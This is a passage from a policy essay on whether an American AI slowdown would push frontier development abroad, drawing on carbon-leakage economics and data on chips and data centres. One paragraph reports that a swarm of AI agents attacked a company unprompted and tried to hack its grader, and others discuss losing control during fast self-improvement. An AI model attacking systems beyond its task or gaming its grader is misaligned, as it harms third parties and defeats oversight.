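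In an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander looks at who won the races for electricity, cars and computers. Some inventors and their companies grew rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber, where falling behind means having somewhat worse aircraft.

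Some technological leads do last, as Arbel and Tokson acknowledge. The leaders in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades because they have factories, capital and skills that are hard to write down. Knowledge about AI models spreads more easily. But the best models need chips made on those machines, so an advantage in compute may last longer than a lead from any single discovery.

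Better models would not be enough to win a war. Bauschard notes that AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains, and that one country might have the best models while another has the best robots. He adds that an overwhelming American lead could be dangerous, because China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the lead became permanent.

The race metaphor fits much better if AI systems begin to build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles every year, American AI is 1.4 times as capable as Chinese AI. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes American AI 64 times as capable.

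Alexander answers that in an extremely fast takeoff, developers would have no time to correct one version before the next appeared, so the winner would probably lose control of its AI. Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth would stay exponential, because limits on chips, factories and electricity would slow it. They expect a rival to catch up once its own systems begin to improve themselves. The hardest case for Alexander is one in which AI improves fast enough for a six-month gap to be decisive, but slowly enough for its developers to keep control.

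This possibility deserves more weight now than when Alexander wrote about electricity and cars. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, and that Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build a successor without human help. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September 2026 that his company was seeing early signs of self-improvement.

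Racing may be a mistake even if the first country to develop advanced AI would dominate the others. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts at the beginning, has good reason to run, but two runners who start level would do better to call the race off. By the same reasoning, the closer China comes to the United States, the more both countries gain from a truce. The runners have to call the race off together, however, and Goldstein and Salib accept that if winning and losing were the only options, each should run as fast as possible.

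## The view that a slowdown must fit within the lead or be agreed

Many supporters of a slowdown accept that foreign rivals will keep developing AI. They conclude that a country can slow down alone only for as long as its lead allows, and that a longer slowdown requires an agreement. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

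Leakage reduces the time available for a slowdown. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China. If Chinese developers continue as before, American companies can delay their work by up to nine months before China catches up. If the slowdown sends money and researchers to China and its developers catch up two months sooner, the Americans have seven months. If Chinese developers instead lose three months because they have less to copy, the Americans have twelve. Supporters of this view can therefore accept some leakage, as long as it leaves enough time for useful safety work.

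### Amodei's plan

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and this had made progress much faster since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

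Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could not have learned much from them about those dangers. Belrose made a similar argument that year. But Amodei considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment, meaning how well an AI's behaviour matches what people intend.

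His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with about the same access as employees, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says they will need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
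3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. But only an agreement with China would let the United States slow down by more than its lead without falling behind. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei thinks the lead is rarely longer than 6 to 12 months. The extra year or two he hopes for would therefore equal or exceed that lead, unless China slowed too or the lead grew.

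Amodei wants to increase the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposals, which include restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment and strengthening protection against the theft and distillation of models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he repeated the argument in November, saying that tighter export controls would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully.

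### Anthropic's delay and the proposed waiting period

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development. The law would let the government block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release.

The waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, would limit self-improvement. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep self-improvement from accelerating out of control while people studied the new model.

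Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety research. Its six-week delay applies to pretraining, the initial stage of training, and is meant to improve the next model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

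These measures would use up very different amounts of the lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated their effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the median result, the six-week delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

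For the legal wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months and, for white-collar automation, 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the rule would apply again to each new model. Lifland generously assumed that the law would take effect in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, and he stresses that the results are very uncertain.

If they are roughly right, the waiting period would fit within the American lead. A five-month delay would leave one month of a six-month lead, or seven months of a twelve-month lead, if Chinese developers kept up their present pace. But five months is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

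Anthropic can delay a model and still develop AI faster than before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working at that speed could stop completely for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to.

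### What other American companies did

Google released its four Gemini 4 models while Anthropic held back, but this is only weak evidence that Google took advantage of the delay. All four releases came before Amodei's essay of 30 November, and Google must have trained the models even earlier. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors about the delay on 26 October, but Google had already begun releasing the models by then. Anthropic also kept releasing its own models, including two on 9 November, although it has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

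The stock market's reaction is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much. But a widely followed share index added the company that same day, so some funds had to buy the shares regardless of the news.

A customer who leaves Anthropic for Google stays with an American developer, so the switch would not be leakage. If a law bound every American developer, dissatisfied customers could turn only to foreign companies. The experience of a single company is therefore a poor guide to a national slowdown. It is also too early to look for effects abroad. If some customers had moved to a Chinese developer on 1 December, their money could hardly have produced a stronger model within days. Even after a year, the effect of Anthropic's delay might be undetectable, because Lifland's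 model puts the delay in capabilities at a few days, while the range of Amodei's estimate of the American lead is six months wide.

Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's restraint. Altman supported the September essay and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If he is right, voluntary pacing will make it harder to misuse the newest models but will do little about models that speed up research inside the companies.

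Amodei calls the spread of good practices a race to the top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This approach works best for a leading company, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic's example therefore also pushes others to race towards superintelligence. The pressure to adopt good practices acts mainly on companies that compete for the same staff and customers, so it may be weak in China.

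### Plan A and Plan B

Lifland welcomes Amodei's second essay but thinks it relies too little on international agreement. He and his colleagues doubt that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, so they believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which is much longer than the American lead.

They recommend that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate Plan A, their proposed international agreement to slow down. Plan A would let each country verify that the others are complying. If negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, the United States would turn to Plan B. It would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and use its lead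 to work on safety. It would also try to slow China down, since each month of delay there would add a month to the American lead.

The opening pause is a national slowdown, so it uses up part of the lead. If talks take four months of a nine-month lead and then fail, Plan B begins with only five months left. Whether the attempt is worth making depends on how long the safety work will take. If it needs five years, the whole lead covers only 15 percent of that, and losing four months matters little compared with a better chance of an agreement. If it needs one year, the lead covers three-quarters of it, and losing four months does serious harm. This may explain much of the disagreement between Lifland and Shulman, who wants to save the lead for later.

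ChinaTalk is more optimistic about acting alone. It concludes that the United States could probably slow down and keep its lead, because Chinese developers depend so much on American advances, and that the United States may not need an agreement. But this conclusion is about moderate measures, such as limits on compute or longer delays before release. The lead might not last through the many years of slower development that Lifland has in mind.

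### A halt by treaty

Campaigners for a pause want the most dangerous work to stop altogether. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Lifland would accept Plan S, a draft treaty from 2025, as an alternative to Plan A. Under Plan S, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards superintelligence but keep using existing AI. Its members would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips so they could check on one another.

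Under such a treaty, the danger would come from countries that stayed out and from members that cheated, as the Soviet Union did with the treaty against biological weapons. Frontier training should be easier to detect than a biological weapons program, because it requires many scarce chips and a lot of electricity. But as algorithms improve, training a dangerous model will take fewer chips, and inspectors will have to find smaller data centers.

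OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI surpasses human intelligence also depends on agreement. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, the limits would change over time and developers would share safety standards for increasingly powerful models. If only one country observed such a limit, it would stop there while its rivals went past it, however large its lead had been.

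### Talks between the United States and China

In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Axios reported in September that the two countries had also agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue. A hotline may keep an accident from turning into a confrontation, but it does not slow AI development, and Trump rejected a slowdown the same month. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, points out an agreement would need both Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, and doubts it will happen.

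Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The accusation has some basis, since Amodei openly wants to deny China chips so that democracies stay ahead. Measures that lengthen the lead may therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Amodei would negotiate with China but keep the export controls. This leaves American negotiators with less to offer, because they could not propose relaxing the controls in return for limits that the United States can verify. The prospect of such a trade would arguably give China a reason to negotiate. It is hard to judge from outside what Chinese leaders would accept, and a hostile newspaper article is weak evidence of what they might agree to in private.

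### How large a lead is enough

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that the United States will ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. They favoured policies that implied a larger lead was always better. A politician who thinks this way can support a slowdown in principle but postpone it indefinitely.

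Qian adds that many Americans look past test results that consistently put Chinese models behind, and find other signs that China is winning, such as its electricity output, which is about twice that of the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and more power can't replace the advanced chips that its AI developers lack. Qian expects the demand to get ahead first to become a permanent argument against regulation unless people confront the anxiety behind it.

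Even a government that had chosen a number would struggle to tell whether it had reached it. ChinaTalk notes that companies often keep their best models private for months, so release dates may understate the American lead. Overestimating the lead is more dangerous. A country that thinks it is nine months ahead when it is six months ahead could slow down for three months too long and find out only when a rival released a better model.

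A government unsure of the size of its lead can leave a margin. If it estimates the lead at 6 to 12 months, it can plan on 6, slow down by no more than 4, and check its rivals' progress along the way. This leaves less time for safety work but makes the government less likely to fall behind by mistake. A law can also fix the length of a delay in advance, as Amodei's waiting period would, so that officials don't have to decide each time whether the lead is large enough. They would still have to decide that whenever the agency considered an extension.

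Bauschard asks why the United States should expect to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, alliances and every other source of national strength. A lead is of little use to a country that loses control of its AI. This is a good reason to use some of the lead for safety work, even if its exact size is unknown.

### Promises that depend on others

In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. A country that offers to slow down only if China does faces the same criticism.

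Two countries might both prefer slowing down together to racing, but keep racing because each fears that the other won't stop. If one promises to slow down on the condition that the other does too, the other can accept without falling behind. But the promise never takes effect if either country would rather race whatever the other does.

Amodei has not said whether he would support a pause that included everyone. thezvi suspects that he would not, because Amodei also objects that a pause would delay the benefits of AI and believes that companies can build it safely. If thezvi is right, China's agreement would not be enough to change Amodei's mind.

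Anthropic's November delay did not depend on its rivals. But Tech Trenches complains that the company alone decides when to end it, and that no outsider saw the original schedule. The author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risks. Embedded evaluators could confirm such claims, though thezvi says companies have not given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. A Chinese official deciding whether to match an American pause would have even less evidence.

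## What carbon leakage research found and how far it applies to AI

Nobody has measured a leakage rate for AI, so all three views rely on judgements about how much work would move abroad. Economists have estimated carbon leakage rates since the early 1990s, first by simulating climate policies and later by studying what happened after countries adopted them. Their estimates range from below zero to 130 percent. Much of the disagreement has identifiable causes, several of which also exist in AI.

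### How carbon leaks

Carbon leaks most visibly through competition. A carbon price makes a country's steel more expensive, so some customers switch to foreign mills that pay nothing for their emissions. Later, steel companies may also build new mills abroad. The counterparts in AI are displacement, where customers switch to foreign developers, and relocation, where developers move their work abroad.

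Carbon can also leak when no factory loses a customer. If a country burns less coal, the world price of coal falls, and people elsewhere burn more of it because it is cheap. Gerlagh and Kuik (2007), in *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers*, built a simple model of each mechanism and compared both with published simulations. The fuel-price model matched the simulations better. In words, it calculates leakage like this:

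*leakage rate = extra fuel burned abroad ÷ (extra fuel burned abroad + fuel that producers stop extracting)*

If a country uses 100 tonnes less coal and mines respond to the lower price by digging 90 tonnes less, other countries burn the remaining 10 tonnes and the leakage rate is 10 percent. If mines dig the same amount at any price, other countries burn all 100 tonnes and the rate is 100 percent.

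A carbon price can also lower emissions abroad through the spread of technology, an effect called negative leakage. The price encourages companies to invent ways of saving energy, and foreign companies may adopt the inventions even though no law requires them to.

### What simulations predict

Most simulations represent the world economy as a set of connected markets. Economists add a carbon price in some countries, calculate how prices and production change everywhere, and compare the emissions with those in a run without the policy. The comparison isolates the policy's effect, but economists have to assume how strongly buyers and producers respond.

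*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collected 310 estimates from 25 such studies. Without tariffs on the carbon in imports, leakage estimates typically ranged from 5 to 25 percent, with an average of 14 percent and a maximum of 41 percent. Leakage was lower when more countries took part and higher when they aimed for deeper emissions cuts. The assumptions that Branger and Quirion tested explained about half of the variation between estimates.

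The estimates are not fully independent. Fourteen of the 25 studies came from one special issue of a journal. Branger and Quirion also point out that modellers compare their results with earlier ones and can change their settings, which may make the estimates more alike.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a newer review of markets in which companies trade permits to emit, reports higher rates. Across 25 simulation studies, leakage averaged 27 percent and ranged from minus 8 to 90 percent. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models, many of which cover only energy or one heavy industry. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation*, for example, puts leakage from the European steel industry at 25 to 30 percent or much higher.

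Chen and colleagues also found that leakage falls by almost five percentage points when a policy covers another tenth of the world's emissions. In one simulation they describe, leakage through competition fell from 28 percent to 3 percent when China joined Europe's effort.

The highest well-known estimate comes from Babiker (2005), *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, which found leakage of up to 130 percent, depending on the type of market, under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries. In Babiker's model, a few large companies dominate each energy-intensive industry and watch what the others do. The companies have increasing returns to scale, so each tonne costs less to make as a company grows.

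The leakage rate can exceed 100 percent because foreign factories may be dirtier. If a steel mill that emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide closes, and a less efficient foreign mill emits 130 tonnes to make the same steel, world emissions rise by 30 tonnes. The counterpart in AI is how dangerous development abroad is compared with development at home, which the leakage rate leaves out.

The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, considered such high leakage rates unlikely in practice. Babiker assumed that buyers treat steel from different countries as identical, but transport costs, local market conditions and product differences all favour nearby producers. The industries most likely to move produced only 15 to 20 percent of industrialised countries' emissions, and governments usually exempted or protected them.

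### What happened after countries acted

*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) was the first study of how the Kyoto Protocol affected trade. Aichele and Felbermayr calculated how much carbon foreign factories had emitted to make each country's imports. They compared countries that had accepted binding limits with countries that had not, and tried to correct for the fact that countries chose whether to commit. An earlier version of the study covered 38 countries and 12 industries from 1995 to 2005.

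Countries with binding limits imported about 8 percent more carbon in goods from countries without them. Combined with an estimate of how much the treaty cut emissions at home, this implies a leakage rate of around 40 percent. In a summary, Felbermayr (2018) said that the treaty had reduced emissions within countries' borders but had not affected their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything a country consumes. If footprints did not change at all, trade offset the entire cut, which is hard to reconcile with a leakage rate of 40 percent. However, footprints may have fallen by too little for the data to detect.

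Other economists dispute the 40 percent estimate. A Kyoto limit applied to all of a country's industries at once, so it is hard to separate the treaty's effect from anything else that happened to the same countries in the same years, such as a recession or a boom in trade with China.

Researchers have also looked for leakage from the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. Naegele and Zaklan found no sign that it shifted trade in manufactured goods towards countries without a carbon price. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of this kind and found an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Dechezleprêtre and co-authors studied multinational companies operating both in Europe and elsewhere, and found no significant evidence that they moved emissions out of Europe.

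Free permits may explain part of this. In the market's first three phases, governments gave vulnerable industries many free permits. A cement maker with free permits for most of its emissions had little reason to leave. Permit prices were also low for long periods, and a report for the UK government noted that this makes the market's effect hard to separate from wider economic changes. These studies show that a mild policy caused little leakage, but they can't show what companies would have done if the policy had cost them more.

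Investment has been more sensitive to carbon markets than trade has. Chen and colleagues pooled four studies and found that investment clearly shifted towards places without carbon markets. German and French companies were among those that invested more abroad. In China's regional pilot markets, where a permit cost only about $5 a tonne on average, companies set up subsidiaries in other regions and countries, and some moved emissions to sister companies that the markets did not cover. By contrast, companies in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama cut emissions even at sites outside their local markets.

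A steelworks runs for decades, so a company may keep its existing one open and build the next one abroad. Trade figures would show no leakage for years. Simulations often miss this too, because many assume that capital cannot leave the country.

Leakage happens faster with electricity because power crosses borders by wire. When several north-eastern American states capped emissions from power stations, they began to import more electricity, mainly from nearby gas-fired plants, and nobody had to build or move anything. In one simulation of California's carbon market, leakage was 45 percent.

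### Energy prices as a stand-in

Because carbon prices were so low, the International Monetary Fund economists Misch and Wingender (2021) studied changes in energy prices instead in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*. Energy prices vary much more and affect factories in a similar way. Their data covered 21 industries in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015. By comparing industries within the same country and year, they could rule out changes that affected the whole economy.

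Misch and Wingender estimate, for example, that if American energy prices rose by 10 percent, emissions from American production would fall by about 145 million tonnes. The carbon in American exports would fall by 8.3 million tonnes, which they assume foreign producers would emit instead. The carbon in imports would rise by 1.6 million tonnes, although this effect is too small to be sure of. Emissions abroad would therefore rise by 9.9 million tonnes, a leakage rate of 7 percent.

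The average leakage rate across all the countries was 25 percent. Large economies had lower rates, such as 14 percent for China and 15 percent for a group of 15 western European countries. Small countries that trade a lot had higher rates, such as 43 percent for Slovakia. The method leaves out the fall in world fuel prices, so the true rates could be higher. It may also miss inventions that spread over longer periods, and counting those would lower the rates.

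### Industries that cannot easily leave

Averages across all industries can hide large differences in mobility. Ederington, Levinson and Minier found that American manufacturing industries that are hard to move relocated little when environmental rules became more expensive. Many heavy polluters are hard to move because they depend on large plants and local customers. In the European investment studies, German and French companies likewise shifted more investment abroad in industries that need less capital or can move easily.

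High costs alone therefore do not make a company leave. A cement works may stay despite a large carbon bill because moving would cost even more, while a company with little equipment may leave over a small bill. AI developers resemble both. Their data centers are expensive and fixed in place, but a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy to another country in hours.

### When leakage is negative

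Gerlagh and Kuik added the spread of technology to a large simulation of the Kyoto Protocol. Without that spread, leakage was 13.8 percent. They then assumed that some of the shift away from fossil fuels came from new energy-saving technology that other countries could adopt freely. Once technology accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the shift, leakage fell to zero or below. *Spill or leak?* (2014), the journal version, reaches the same conclusion. However, Gerlagh and Kuik did not model the political, cultural and economic barriers that slow the spread of real technologies.

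Fullerton, Karney and Baylis (2011), in *Negative Leakage*, found another way a carbon tax can reduce emissions elsewhere. A taxed power company might replace its coal plants with wind turbines, which require a lot of capital. Some of that capital comes from other industries or countries, which then produce and pollute less. The economists call this the abatement resource effect.

The effect occurs only if capital or workers can move between the two places. It outweighs ordinary leakage, making total leakage negative, when the taxed companies can replace carbon more easily than their customers can switch to untaxed products. Total leakage is positive when switching products is easier.

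Carbone's *Linking Numerical and Analytical Models of Carbon Leakage* tested this idea in a detailed simulation of a tax on emissions from electricity. With ordinary assumptions, leakage was 9.5 percent. Leakage was negative in only a few other runs, all of which assumed that fuel prices would not fall when the electricity industry bought less fuel. The abatement resource effect may be real, but in this model falling fuel prices usually outweighed it.

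This theory suggests that leakage depends on the design of an AI slowdown as well as its length. A law that requires much more safety testing occupies chips and skilled researchers, some of whom might otherwise have worked for foreign developers. A cap on training leaves chips and researchers idle, and foreign developers may get them. Even if each law delayed the next American model by three months, the testing law could cause negative leakage and the cap positive leakage.

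### Whether the danger adds up

Climate harm depends only on total emissions, but an AI catastrophe may depend on a single developer. If a cap removes 100 units of training at home and adds 20 abroad, the leakage rate is 20 percent however those 20 units are distributed. If 20 small foreign developers gain one unit each, perhaps none of them trains anything close to the frontier. But if one careless developer gains all 20, it may train the most dangerous model in the world.

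The danger might also come mainly from whoever first reaches a certain level of capability. A restriction would then affect global risk by changing who gets there first, how careful they are and how much time everyone has to prepare. Reducing training by developers far behind the frontier would hardly matter.

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a market in permits for computing power, modelled on carbon trading. He accepts that "compute is not harm", and would require a developer with weak safeguards to hold more permits for the same amount of compute. This is a sensible way to account for differences in danger between developers, but the scheme still relies on a total across all of them, which could fall even as the most reckless developer became more dangerous.

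Adding up risk across countries, as carbon leakage research does with emissions, works better for some AI risks than for others. If each widely available model gives criminals another chance to cause harm, more models probably mean more danger. Adding up works worst for the risk of losing control of a system far ahead of all the others.

### A few companies and a shortage of chips

Thousands of factories emit carbon, so the unusual decisions of individual companies tend to cancel out. Because only a handful of companies train frontier models, the leakage rate for AI could jump from almost nothing to very high if one of them moved abroad or one foreign government decided to fund a rival. An average leakage rate from other industries would not predict such a jump.

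Babiker's assumptions also fit AI better than they fit steel. Training a model is a large one-time expense, and the developer can then sell the model to millions of customers, which gives large companies an advantage. Sending a model's answer across the world costs almost nothing. Many customers can switch to a foreign model within days, although some will stay because they worry about security or need compatibility with their other software. The IPCC's reasons for dismissing very high leakage are therefore weaker for AI.

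However, Babiker's result also requires foreign producers to expand, which a chip shortage could prevent. Misch and Wingender describe theoretical work by Baccianti and Schenker in which foreign companies respond to weaker competition by raising their prices instead of their output, and their emissions fall. An AI developer that could not buy more chips might also raise its prices instead of its output if many new customers arrived.

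Chips could also produce a version of the fuel-price channel. If American developers had to use fewer chips, manufacturers could sell the spare ones to someone else. As long as developers want more chips than factories can make, manufacturers would sell most of the spare chips and total production would barely fall, as with the mines that dig the same amount of coal at any price. These sales would not necessarily cause an equal amount of leakage, because the buyer might be an American hospital or a company that uses the chips to run existing models. Export controls would also keep some of them out of China.

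A dominant supplier can weaken this channel. *Unilateral Climate Policy* simulates a European climate policy and how OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, responds. When OPEC uses its market power, the oil price rises, people outside Europe use less oil, and leakage falls from almost 20 percent to less than 10. A dominant chipmaker could also cut production to keep its prices high, but it has little reason to do so while customers are waiting for more chips.

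### Racing and copying

Carbon emissions are a by-product that governments would rather not have, and emitting more gives a country no advantage over its rivals. In AI, the capability that creates the danger is also what companies and governments want, so a rival may respond to a slowdown by investing more than its customers' demand would justify.

Carbon simulations usually leave out other governments' policy responses. Gerlagh and Kuik, for example, take other countries' climate policies as given. Fullerton and colleagues mention a model by Copeland and Taylor in which the second country becomes richer when the first cuts emissions, and chooses to tax its own pollution more heavily. If one country slowed AI development, a rival government might likewise slow down too, or it might race. Carbon research offers almost no evidence on which is more likely.

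Copying reduces leakage in both fields, but for different reasons. A climate policy gives other countries new clean technology to adopt, whereas an AI slowdown leaves them fewer advances to copy. Copying also matters more in AI because it can take only months, while a country may need decades to replace its steelworks.

Safety research is the closest thing in AI to clean technology. If developers used a slowdown to find a cheap way of making models more reliable, foreign companies might adopt it because their customers also want reliable models. The amount of development abroad would stay the same, but it would carry less risk. A method that made models safer but slower or less useful would probably spread less.

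### Mild policies and drastic ones

The best evidence on carbon leakage comes from policies that cost companies little. Misch and Wingender warn that a large price increase might cause a different response from a small one, so economists cannot simply scale up their leakage rates. Simulation results are also inconclusive. Branger and Quirion found that deeper emissions cuts lead to more leakage, but Chen and colleagues found no significant effect.

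Testing and disclosure rules for AI are comparable to a low carbon price because they add a small cost and leave companies free to carry on. A cap on training forbids an activity outright, and a company that would never move to save 1 percent of its costs might well move if staying meant abandoning its main product. The low leakage rates from Europe's carbon market are therefore some evidence that light AI rules would cause little leakage, but they provide very little evidence about a pause.

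Leakage also depends on how long a slowdown lasts. Investment leakage builds up as companies choose sites for new plants, and a six-month pause might end before a developer could finish a data center abroad. A pause with no fixed end would give companies more reason to build elsewhere. Existing workloads could move much sooner, as electricity purchases did in the American states, if a foreign data center had room for them.

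### What carries over to AI

The method for measuring carbon leakage also applies to AI, including Misch and Wingender's warning that a change in trade is not enough to calculate a leakage rate. Carbon imports rose only 8 percent after Kyoto, but that rise may have offset 40 percent of the cut in emissions. Similarly, if a Chinese developer gained 8 percent more customers during an American slowdown, calculating the leakage rate would also require knowing how much additional frontier training the new revenue paid for and how much training American companies had given up.

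Researchers studying AI will have much less data than Aichele and Felbermayr did, because there are few frontier developers and a national slowdown might happen only once. Before a slowdown starts, it would help to record where companies plan to build data centers, how many chips they have ordered and where their researchers work. Carbon leakage appeared in investment figures when there was almost none in trade figures, so changes in these measures may reveal AI leakage earlier than model releases do.

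As with carbon, leakage in AI also depends on how easily the activity can move, and it shrinks as a restriction covers more of the world. An American restriction, for example, would cover more computing capacity than a British one. In AI, though, which countries are left out matters more than their share of that capacity. An agreement covering 95 percent of the world's computing power could still fail if one reckless developer held the remaining 5 percent.

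The percentages from carbon leakage research do not apply to AI. The 14 percent average in Branger and Quirion's review depends on how much coal is mined when prices fall and how readily builders switch to imported steel. Anyone assessing an AI slowdown should test a wide range of leakage rates, including negative ones and some above 100 percent, and look for evidence from AI itself to narrow the range.

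## Whether AI developers can move abroad

To escape a national slowdown, a frontier developer would need chips, electricity, staff, money and its existing models in another country. It could move some of these within hours, but others would take years to replace.

### Chips and electricity

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there. About 10 percent has ended up in China, including chips made there. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers only large systems, put China's share at about 15 percent in March 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that little information about China's computing infrastructure is public, so the Chinese figures are probably too low.

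Developers can fly chips to another continent in a day or two, but the chips need a building with enough electricity and cooling. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) found that American AI data centers had 9.2 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024. If companies carry out their published plans, the United States will have 35.3 gigawatts by 2030, China 2.5 and the United Kingdom, in third place, 1.4. Even if developers leaving the United States used all of Britain's capacity in 2030, they would have less than a sixth of what American data centers had in 2024.

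Developers can sometimes open new sites quickly. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI equipped its first large data center, in Memphis, in about four months, but it started with an empty factory and brought in gas turbines. A project that has to wait for a building and a grid connection usually takes years.

A developer could also shift its computing abroad by installing new chips there and leaving its existing ones in place. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of an annual survey of AI. If a developer's own compute grew that fast and it put every new chip abroad, 70 percent of its compute would be outside the United States after one year and 91 percent after two. The developer would need permission to export the chips and enough electricity at the new sites.

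Foreign capacity may become large enough for AI developers to move abroad even if the United States stays far ahead. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects China to own around 15 percent of the world's AI compute by 2031, Europe 5 percent and all other countries except the United States 11 percent, which leaves about 69 percent for the United States. But the forecast also lists very large projects outside the United States, Europe and China that add up to almost 24 gigawatts, more than twice American capacity in 2024. Some may never be finished, and frontier training will need more power by 2031.

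Several of the largest foreign projects are in the Gulf. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) attributes the region's appeal to financial incentives, available land and governments that want to diversify their economies. War has made building there riskier, and in April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could delay data centers and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Companies planned these projects before any American slowdown, so they are not leakage, but they would give a restricted developer somewhere to go.

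Most frontier developers rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Renting saves a developer a great deal of money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that a computing cluster typically costs about ten times as much as one training run on it. A developer that rents can switch to a foreign data center without buying chips. But if an American company owns that data center, the developer still depends on a supplier that has to obey American law.

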